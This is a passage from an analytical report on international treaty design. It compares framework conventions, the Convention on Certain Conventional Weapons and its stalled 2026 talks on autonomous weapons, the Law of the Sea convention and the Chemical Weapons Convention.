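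The liability protocols had a different problem. Even most of the states that signed them did not want to be bound. Signing in the weeks after a conference had almost no downside for a government, but ratifying would have exposed its exporters and factories to claims. Staying out carried no penalty, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join.

### Institutions designed to do nothing

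In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, challenges the assumption made so far that states want later rules when they create a framework. He argues that governments deliberately create some institutions without the power to make policy, both to hide failed negotiations and to deflect later demands for action. A government under pressure can reply "We don't need anything else," as the Ecopolitics Podcast puts it in an episode with Dimitrov, and point to the institution.

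Dimitrov's main example is forests. At the Rio summit in 1992, many industrial countries wanted a forest convention. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused because they saw it as a limit on the use of their own land, and the summit produced only non-binding principles. Two temporary UN bodies discussed the question until 2000 without agreement. Governments then created the UN Forum on Forests, which includes every UN member but cannot bind them. They put off the treaty question for five years and in 2007 settled for another non-binding text.

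This history fits Dimitrov's account, but it also fits a simpler one in which states disagreed for fifteen years and kept talking. The governments that opposed a treaty in 1992 would probably have blocked one even if the forum had not existed. To show that the forum made things worse, a researcher would need evidence that governments or campaigners who wanted a treaty gave up because the forum existed. The dispute over whether the climate convention delayed action remains unsettled because the same kind of evidence is missing.

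Unlike a framework convention, the forum also has no treaty behind it and no promise of protocols. When a government cites a framework convention as proof that it is acting, other governments can ask where the protocols are at the regular meetings it has to attend. A framework therefore protects an inactive government from criticism less reliably than a purely advisory forum does. The desertification convention suggests that a framework can still provide that protection for decades, particularly when the countries that want more are poor.

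### Whether choosing a framework is already a sign of deadlock

Matz-Lück argues, as Villalobos and Maas summarise it, that states choose a framework because they are already at a stalemate over the details. They face the same stalemate when they draft the first protocol with specific, enforceable duties, so that work will be long and difficult too. On this account, a framework can stall even if states negotiate in good faith.

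If this is right, the record of framework conventions makes the form look worse than it is. States use frameworks for the subjects they disagree on most, so the rules would arrive late even if the form made no difference. States might never have agreed to a comprehensive treaty on the same subjects.

The argument doesn't fit every case. The UN General Assembly chose a framework for climate change before talks had begun, partly by analogy with ozone, and health officials did much the same for tobacco. The subject of the stalemate also matters, because a framework can outlast a disagreement over facts much more easily than one over who pays. The dispute over CFCs eased quickly, partly because it was about uncertain science and the cost of substitutes. The dispute over desertification is mainly about whether rich countries should accept firm obligations towards poor ones, and better soil science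 does little to resolve that.

### When a thin treaty is better than none

Villalobos and Maas give the usual defence of vague conventions, that any agreement is arguably better than leaving a subject unregulated. Regular conferences or networks of national officials can fill the gaps over time. General duties also set only a minimum, so ambitious governments can do more. The desertification convention gives this defence some support. In 2015 its parties invited countries to set voluntary targets for halting the net loss of healthy land, and more than a hundred agreed to do so. This would have been harder to organise without the convention and its meetings.

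It is less clear how often such targets change what governments do. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) note that many treaties set ambitious goals with little legal obligation behind them. Many scholars claim that such goals influence policy on human rights and development, but Benveniste and colleagues found few studies that test this for environmental treaties. The case for thin treaties is therefore plausible but largely untested.

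The defence also depends on what would have happened otherwise. No group of countries was about to sign binding limits on land degradation in 1994, so the convention probably didn't displace a stronger agreement. The defence fails if some states were ready to accept firm rules among themselves but gave them up to keep the other states in the agreement. It also fails if governments treat the minimum as all they have to do, and Villalobos and Maas accept that some will.

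Delay also matters because some harms cannot be undone. A liability rule adopted twenty years late can still compensate the victims of later accidents, but no rule can bring back an extinct species. Even Villalobos and Maas warn that some of AI's risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair, and they doubt that states can safely begin with vague duties alone.

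## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the failed protocol on autonomous weapons

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 together with three protocols, so it was more than a framework from the start. They have since added two more, the last in 2003. In November 2026 the 128 parties considered a sixth protocol, on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but could not agree to begin negotiating it.

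### An umbrella without weapons rules

The convention's full title refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, but these are all in the protocols. The convention's own eleven articles cover matters such as which conflicts it applies to, how states join and how they can add protocols.

| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
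| I, non-detectable fragments | October 1980 | December 1983 | Bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II, mines and booby-traps | October 1980, amended May 1996 | December 1983, amended version December 1998 | Limits how armies use mines and, since the amendment, requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable |
| III, incendiary weapons | October 1980 | December 1983 | Limits incendiary attacks on military targets among civilians |
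| IV, blinding lasers | October 1995 | July 1998 | Bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently |
| V, explosive remnants of war | November 2003 | November 2006 | Requires parties to clear unexploded munitions from territory they control |

A state that joins must accept at least two protocols of its choice, one more than under the Barcelona Convention for the Mediterranean. Some of the protocols require very little. Protocol I is one sentence long and bans a weapon that hardly any army had. The United States joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II and accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009.

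A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only the states that accept it. But the convention requires governments to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus. A state can therefore refuse to be bound by a protocol and also stop the others from adopting it.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before wide use

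In the 1980s Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began to warn about lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. By 1995 the US Army was developing one such weapon and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. That October the parties to the convention adopted a protocol banning the use of these lasers, before any army had used them widely. By May 2026, 111 states had accepted the protocol, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

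The ban required armies to give up little. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident. It also allows states to develop and produce the banned weapons. The United States resisted a ban at first, but in September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind, and the protocol that followed six weeks later used almost the same definition. For the United States at least, the protocol was shallow in the sense used here, because it confirmed a decision the Pentagon had already made.

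Campaigners often cite this protocol as a precedent for autonomous weapons. It shows that states can ban a weapon under the consensus rule before it spreads. It is weaker evidence that they would agree to ban autonomous weapons, because the leading armies had decided they could do without blinding lasers.

### Landmines and cluster munitions leave the convention

The parties had less success with landmines, which many armies used. At a review conference in 1995 and 1996, dozens of governments wanted a ban, but several military powers did not, so the parties settled for an amended Protocol II. It required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and many of them to deactivate themselves, but let states delay some of these requirements for up to nine years.

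In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it outside the convention, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999. Its parties may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer the mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years. They must also clear mined land within ten years, though they can ask for more time.

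Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. When a review conference in November 2006 failed to agree to negotiate limits on them, Norway began separate talks. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. It entered into force in August 2010.

Both are separate, narrow treaties that went much further than any text that could have reached consensus. Parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some governments outside it. The United States, for example, has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although that restraint began before the treaty and may have had other causes.

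The drawback was that China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa treaty because of the threat from Russia. A state can find it hard to keep to a ban that its most dangerous neighbour has not joined.

The older convention still restricts landmine use by states outside the Ottawa treaty. All five large military powers that stayed out of the treaty accepted the convention's amended Protocol II, and the five states that left the treaty remain bound by that protocol. The convention has no equivalent protocol for cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States supported one that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, but about fifty states rejected it, mostly because they thought it would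 legitimise newer ones. These states wanted a stronger rule, and they could block the protocol because adopting it required consensus. They protected the standard set in Oslo, but the countries with the largest stocks accepted no limit.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's mandates have advanced slowly. In 2021 the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the group, called this wording "a carefully crafted formula". It let governments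 draft possible rules before deciding whether those rules would be binding.

Russia made ordinary meetings difficult. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The annual meeting a year later lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

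The experts nevertheless made progress. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that 66 of them were parties to the convention.

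The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes systems where the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the experts agreed that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command and set suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of an attack. Operators should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The experts also called for safeguards against bias in data and relying too much on a machine's judgement.

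The experts had worked on the understanding, stated in an earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That rule is meant for package deals, but the group had few issues to trade, so in practice it mostly let each objector block the whole text. The ICRC complained that the final elements restated general principles of the law of war and contained no agreed prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC noted that the second ban had wide support but was still left out of the final text.

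### Three proposals for a mandate

The group's mandate ended with this report, so the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, *Spoiler Alert*.

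The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

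The argument from speed is partly right. Protocols IV and V each took almost three years to enter into force, and on that schedule a protocol adopted in November 2027 would bind its first parties in the autumn of 2030, later than the American text would be ready. But speed was probably not the main concern of the United States, which wanted more than twice as long to write voluntary guidance as the seven states wanted for a treaty.

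Russia argued that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also cited its own earlier paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call on the convention's parties to move towards negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China was among nine countries that abstained.

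### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that on the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the agenda and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the meeting. Delegates talked informally for the rest of the week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the mandate then changed.

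| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
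| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the convention is already a framework. The treaty's supporters made most of the later concessions, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters feared leaving with nothing (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

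Russia reportedly still rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's own title contains almost the same phrase. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold bases this account on talk in the corridors and in a closed room, and Lex International is not a neutral observer, but the final wording matches the account.

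The negotiators announced their agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of the final document, the parties endorsed the September elements and gave the experts ten days of meetings a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 the experts must agree by consensus on a report recommending whether the parties should adopt the result of their work as a binding protocol. The parties also recorded that they had been unable to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for their conference.

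Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favorably, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

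The change of verb may matter least, though it attracted the most attention. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted a binding treaty five years later. A mandate to "negotiate" does not guarantee an agreement. In 2002 the parties to the weapons convention agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, also without deciding whether it would be binding, and adopted Protocol V within a year. In 2007 they agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but four years later they had no agreement.

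Dropping the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was a larger loss, because the experts can now fulfil their mandate by restating existing law. The group has still moved from possible measures in 2021 to elements in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. At that pace a binding protocol is some way off, and the weapons are developing faster than the talks. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to Stanciuc, whereas it gave up blinding lasers in 1995, before the parties banned them.

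### The design, the consensus rule or the military powers

The convention's umbrella design is the least likely reason that states failed to agree on an autonomous weapons protocol. They agreed to protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war under the same design and the same consensus rule. A protocol on autonomous weapons would have bound only the states that accepted it, which, if anything, should have made Russia and the United States less anxious about one. They presumably resisted because a treaty can put pressure on states that do not join, as the landmine ban did.

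The design may have caused harm less directly, by keeping the subject in one forum. Norway started separate talks on cluster munitions within months of the failure in 2006, but supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have stayed with the convention for twelve years, partly because it includes the countries that are building these weapons.

The consensus rule decided the outcome in November. As in the climate talks, it let a few objectors weaken what most governments wanted. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. If approval had required only two-thirds of the 128 parties, or 86 votes, a proposal for a protocol would probably have passed, unless many of the 98 were observers or changed their minds.

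Japan has made the best case for keeping the consensus rule. It told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if countries with advanced technology took part, and that this required consensus. A protocol without China, North Korea and Russia would limit Japan's forces but not theirs. The departures from the Ottawa treaty show that this worry is reasonable. But consensus has so far produced no rules on these weapons for the military powers or for Japan.

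A vote would have produced negotiations, but it could not have made Russia or the United States ratify the result. Their unwillingness is therefore a deeper cause of the failure than the consensus rule. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany avoided the word "protocol". When the leading military powers were willing to give up a weapon, as with blinding lasers, the consensus rule did not prevent a ban.

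Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. The General Assembly vote suggests that others would join them, though a government that voted for talks within the convention might not join talks without the United States. They could move quickly, since the landmine ban took fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation to signature. Their treaty would probably influence states outside it less than the landmine ban did, because investigators can identify a mine from its remains, but the same drone may attack with or without a human decision depending on its software. The talks in Geneva could continue alongside a separate treaty, which could lead to the same arrangement as for landmines, with a strict ban for willing states and a weaker text for the rest.

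## Everything in one text: the law of the sea and chemical weapons

A state can belong to the weapons convention for decades and refuse its rules on the weapons it values most, but two treaties from the same period give their parties no such choice. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, negotiated from 1973 to 1982 and in force since 1994, regulates almost every use of the oceans. The Chemical Weapons Convention, negotiated from 1980 to 1992 and in force since 1997, covers a single class of weapon completely, from development to destruction, and includes a system of inspections.

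### Four treaties in 1958, one in 1982

Governments first wrote the law of the sea as separate treaties. In 1958 a UN conference in Geneva split a single draft of 73 articles into four conventions and an optional protocol on settling disputes. States could join one convention without the others, and the figures in the International Law Commission's *Law of the sea* (2023) show that participation was uneven.

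| Treaty of 1958 | In force | Parties by October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| High seas | September 1962 | 62 |
| Optional protocol on disputes | September 1962 | 37 |
| Continental shelf | June 1964 | 57 |
| Territorial sea | September 1964 | 51 |
| Fishing and conservation | March 1966 | 37 |

Canada ratified only the convention on the continental shelf. Beesley (1983), in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, explains that Canada liked that convention and was planning actions that the others might not allow. Beesley led Canada's delegation to the later talks, where Canada argued for a single convention so that states could no longer choose which parts to ratify.

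The 1958 treaties also did not set the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water over which a coastal state has sovereignty. A second conference failed to settle it in 1960. When the third conference opened in 1973, 25 states still claimed the traditional three nautical miles, 66 claimed twelve and eight claimed 200, according to a United Nations (1998) history of the convention. Many of these states were newly independent, and most new states had never joined the 1958 treaties.

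The major powers wanted the new conference to deal with what they called a "manageable package" of issues. Developing countries, along with Canada and Norway, considered this piecemeal. They argued that states could not settle some of the questions without settling all of them. In 1970 the UN General Assembly agreed to a conference on the whole subject.

### Passage through straits in return for coastal zones

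The bargain over straits shows why the issues were hard to separate. If the states on both shores claim twelve miles, their territorial waters cover any strait less than 24 miles wide. Under the three-mile rule, they covered only straits less than six miles wide. The wider limit would have eliminated the international waters in more than 100 straits, including Gibraltar (eight miles wide) and Hormuz (21 miles).

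Foreign ships would still have had a right of "innocent passage" through these straits, but that right requires submarines to surface and show their flag, and it does not allow foreign aircraft to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore insisted on free passage, while the states along the straits did not want foreign warships so close to their shores.

The final text gave coastal states a twelve-mile territorial sea and an exclusive economic zone of 200 miles, in which they control the fish, oil and other resources. It gave the naval powers a new right of "transit passage", under which ships and aircraft may pass through straits without interference as long as they keep moving and do not threaten the coastal state. The package gave both sides a reason to sign, whereas coastal states would have gained little from a separate treaty on straits, and naval powers little from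 one on fishing zones.

Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* describes how negotiators kept such trades together. They worked by consensus and treated every agreement as provisional until the whole text was ready, voting only if all efforts at consensus had failed. The conference began without a draft, and from 1975 its committee chairs wrote one. Delegates could change a passage only by winning broad support for an alternative, which made it harder for a single delegation to hold up the work by restating its position.

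The alliances also shifted from issue to issue. Coastal states, landlocked states, naval powers and countries with mines on land each formed groups, and most of these included both rich and poor countries. Beesley recalls that the coastal and landlocked groups would announce their numbers to show that each could block a two-thirds vote, which encouraged both to negotiate.

Each state had accepted some provisions in return for others, so a state that could exclude the parts it disliked would have kept its gains without making the concessions it had agreed to. Article 309, in the United Nations' *Final Provisions*, therefore forbids reservations unless another article expressly allows them. One of the few permitted exceptions lets a state exclude disputes about military activities from the convention's compulsory settlement procedures.

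### The seabed rules that had to be rewritten

Beesley estimated that negotiators agreed on more than 97 per cent of the articles by consensus. The main exception was Part XI, on mining the deep seabed beyond national limits. In the 1970s many governments expected companies to begin collecting nodules soon, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt that lie on the ocean floor about five kilometres down. Developing countries wanted an international public company, the Enterprise, to do the mining, while industrial countries wanted an international authority to license private companies.

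The 1982 text allowed both, but it also limited production and required private miners to share their technology with the Enterprise and with developing countries. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the United States reopened the subject and proposed 66 pages of amendments. A group of smaller industrial countries tried until the last day to find a compromise, but failed. The United States voted against the convention, which the conference adopted on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

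The convention needed 60 ratifications and received the last of them in November 1993. Iceland was the only Western industrial state that had ratified. The convention was due to enter into force a year later, which would have left mostly poor countries to pay for a mining authority that the states with mining companies did not recognise.

The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on Part XI in 1990, and they produced an agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect. The headings of *1994 Agt on Part XI* (1994) list the subjects governments reopened, including costs, the Enterprise, voting, technology transfer and production policy. Governments dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and gave the main groups of states, including the industrial countries, the power to block decisions in the mining authority's council.

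The 1994 agreement also removed a provision of the 1982 text that would have let a review conference change the mining system for every party once three quarters of them had ratified the change. The United States had objected that this could bind it without its consent. Parties to the Montreal Protocol accept a similar but narrower risk.

Governments could not make these changes through the convention's amendment procedure, which required the approval of a council and an assembly that did not yet exist. Instead, they wrote a second treaty and declared that the two formed a single instrument. Any state that ratified the convention from then on accepted both. Earlier parties could sign the new agreement and become bound after a year if they did not opt out. Seventeen countries became bound this way on the same day in July 1995.

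The new agreement quickly brought more states into the convention. According to the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*, Australia and Germany joined in October 1994, Italy in January 1995, France and Japan in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997. Anderson (1995), in *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, notes that Germany, in its accession documents, called the link between Part XI and the new agreement fundamental. By February 2026 the convention had 172 parties, including the European Union. Seventeen parties, among them Egypt and Iraq, ratified the convention before the agreement and have never formally accepted it.

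The treaty was probably easier to repair because seabed mining had proved much less profitable than expected, so developing countries were giving up rules that had not yet earned them anything. The 1982 negotiators had written their most elaborate provisions for an industry that did not exist, and in January 2026 the mining authority still did not permit commercial mining.

### Taking part of the package

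The United States has never joined the convention. President Clinton sent it and the 1994 agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has since recommended approval in two Congresses, but the full Senate has never voted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026). Opponents argue that the country already has most of the benefits and that joining would only add burdens.

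They have a point about the benefits. The United States treats much of the convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. On this view, its ships and aircraft have the right of transit passage through international straits whether or not it is a party. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the end of the conference, disputed this in a 1983 discussion printed as *Audience Response*, arguing that transit passage was a new right that the parties had gained by making concessions elsewhere. Bruce Harlow, an American admiral, replied that navies had always used these straits and that the conference had only put an existing right into new words. Beesley sided with Koh and told the Americans, "you just cannot have your cake and eat it too".

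Treves thinks courts can now presume that most of the law of the sea convention's rules reflect customary law, except for those on institutions. This makes the rules more stable, but it weakens the package, because a powerful state can stay outside the convention and still rely on the parts it wanted, as the United States largely has.

The United States can also act against the part of the convention it rejected. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a national law, rather than through the international authority. Duke Law (2026) reports that a year later an agency was considering an application from The Metals Company, and quotes a lawyer's warning that the United States might be violating customary law. American permits also give investors limited protection. An official notice from 2017, quoted in the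 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, says that a company's rights under them "are not secured internationally".

World trade negotiators gave countries a much stronger reason to join. In earlier rounds of talks, countries had been able to sign some agreements and ignore others, as with the 1958 sea conventions. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, was instead a package deal, which negotiators called a "single undertaking". Developing countries accepted rules on patents and services, partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for farm goods and textiles. Governments signed the result in April 1994 and created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the package risked losing the trade rights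 it already had with them. The same method failed in the Doha Round, launched in 2001 and due to finish by 2005. Talks broke down in 2008, largely over how far India and other developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers. Because all the subjects were tied together, that dispute also held up those on which agreement was closer. WTO members later settled some of these separately, including customs procedures in 2013 and some fishing subsidies in 2022.

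### Twelve years of talks on chemical weapons

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had far fewer issues to trade against each other. Governments had banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, but not making or owning them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1972 they banned biological weapons separately, in a short treaty without inspections in which they also promised to continue talks on chemical weapons.

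The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva, set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and began drafting a full treaty in 1984. Inspections were the main obstacle. The Soviet Union had long resisted short-notice foreign inspections but accepted the principle in 1987. The following year Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja, which made the subject more urgent. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty.

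The conference completed the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January. The conference works by consensus, like the parties to the weapons convention, but this did not prevent agreement because the two countries with by far the largest stocks both wanted a ban.

Practical preparation also helped. Governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants during the talks, and chemical companies advised on how to protect trade secrets. By 1992 negotiators had a fair idea of which procedures would work. They also understood the technology, since most of the important agents dated from the First World War or the decades just after.

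Some of the destruction under the convention was already planned, since the US Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its older chemical weapons. But the convention required the United States and Russia to destroy all their chemical weapons, and it opened private factories in every member country to international inspectors. Few governments would have accepted such inspections without a treaty.

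### A ban defined by purpose, with lists for inspectors

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a general definition of chemical weapons instead of listing every one. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

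Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, and waterworks and factories everywhere use it. But it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town, which inspectors concluded had happened in Syria.

The lists, which the convention calls schedules, have a different job. They tell governments what to declare and inspectors where to look.

| List | Kind of chemical | Example | Main controls |
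|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives, with few or no other uses | Sarin | No more than one tonne in total per country, only for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Serious risk, but some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Declaration above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspections above ten times that |
| Schedule 3 | Industrial chemicals made in large quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declaration of plants making over 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 tonnes |

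Inspectors can also visit plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals, because a government could convert some of these plants to weapons production. A new poison that is missing from the lists is still banned, although its absence leaves a gap in monitoring.

The convention also restricts trade with states that stay outside. Since 2000, for example, parties have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. The American chemical industry, which stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. The Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before the convention entered into force.

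### Inspections and the destruction record

A new party has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has, the factories that made them and its relevant chemical industry. The Verification Annex, which is much longer than the convention's 24 articles, sets out how inspectors check these declarations, including how much notice they must give, what equipment they may bring, how they take samples and how long they may stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors. Some draft AI treaties borrow from this system.

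Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The inspected government must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, but may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some rooms. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory request.

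The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the United States limited its obligations through a 1998 law. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. It seems to conflict with the convention, and it shows that a ban on reservations cannot fully prevent countries from weakening a detailed treaty through national laws.

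The destruction record is still among the best in arms control. Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors confirmed that all of it had been destroyed by July 2023. The drafters had set a deadline of April 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia did not finish until 2017 and the United States until 2023, mainly because destroying old munitions safely near towns was difficult and expensive. The other parties let both countries continue past the final deadline under closer reporting, since punishing them would not have destroyed the weapons any faster.

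These figures cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, and in 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. A nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union was found in an English city after Russia had declared its stocks destroyed.

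### Adding new nerve agents to the list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in secret Soviet laboratories. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Poisoning people with a Novichok was already illegal under the convention's general definition. But Novichoks were not on its lists, so no government had to declare small quantities of them or the laboratories that made them.

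All changes to the lists of chemicals go through a simplified procedure, which is also available for administrative and technical changes to most other parts of the annexes. A party sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who assesses it within 60 days. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the council is in favour and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It binds all parties 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval, without ratification. If a party objects, the annual conference of the parties can decide by a two-thirds vote.

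In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks. The council recommended the addition in January 2019. Russia objected, which sent the proposal to the conference. Russia also put forward its own list, and governments and the OPCW's staff spent much of that year discussing which chemicals on it met the criteria for Schedule 1. In November 2019 the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

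Without the objection, the change could have taken effect in about a year. Even so, twenty months is quick for a binding rule that covers 193 states. The Kigali Amendment to the ozone protocol took more than two years after adoption just to enter into force.

The parties were much slower to propose the change. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the existence of the Novichok programme in the early 1990s and published formulas for the agents in 2008. Governments knew for at least ten years that the lists omitted these agents but did not add them, partly because they worried that public discussion would help others make the agents. It took an attack to make them act, and they then added chemicals to the lists for the first time since the convention took effect. The simplified procedure made the change faster once governments wanted it.

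### How each text copes with change

| | Law of the sea convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the main text | A conference adopts the change, by consensus if possible. It binds only states that ratify, once two thirds of the parties have done so | One vote against defeats the change. Otherwise it binds all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified |
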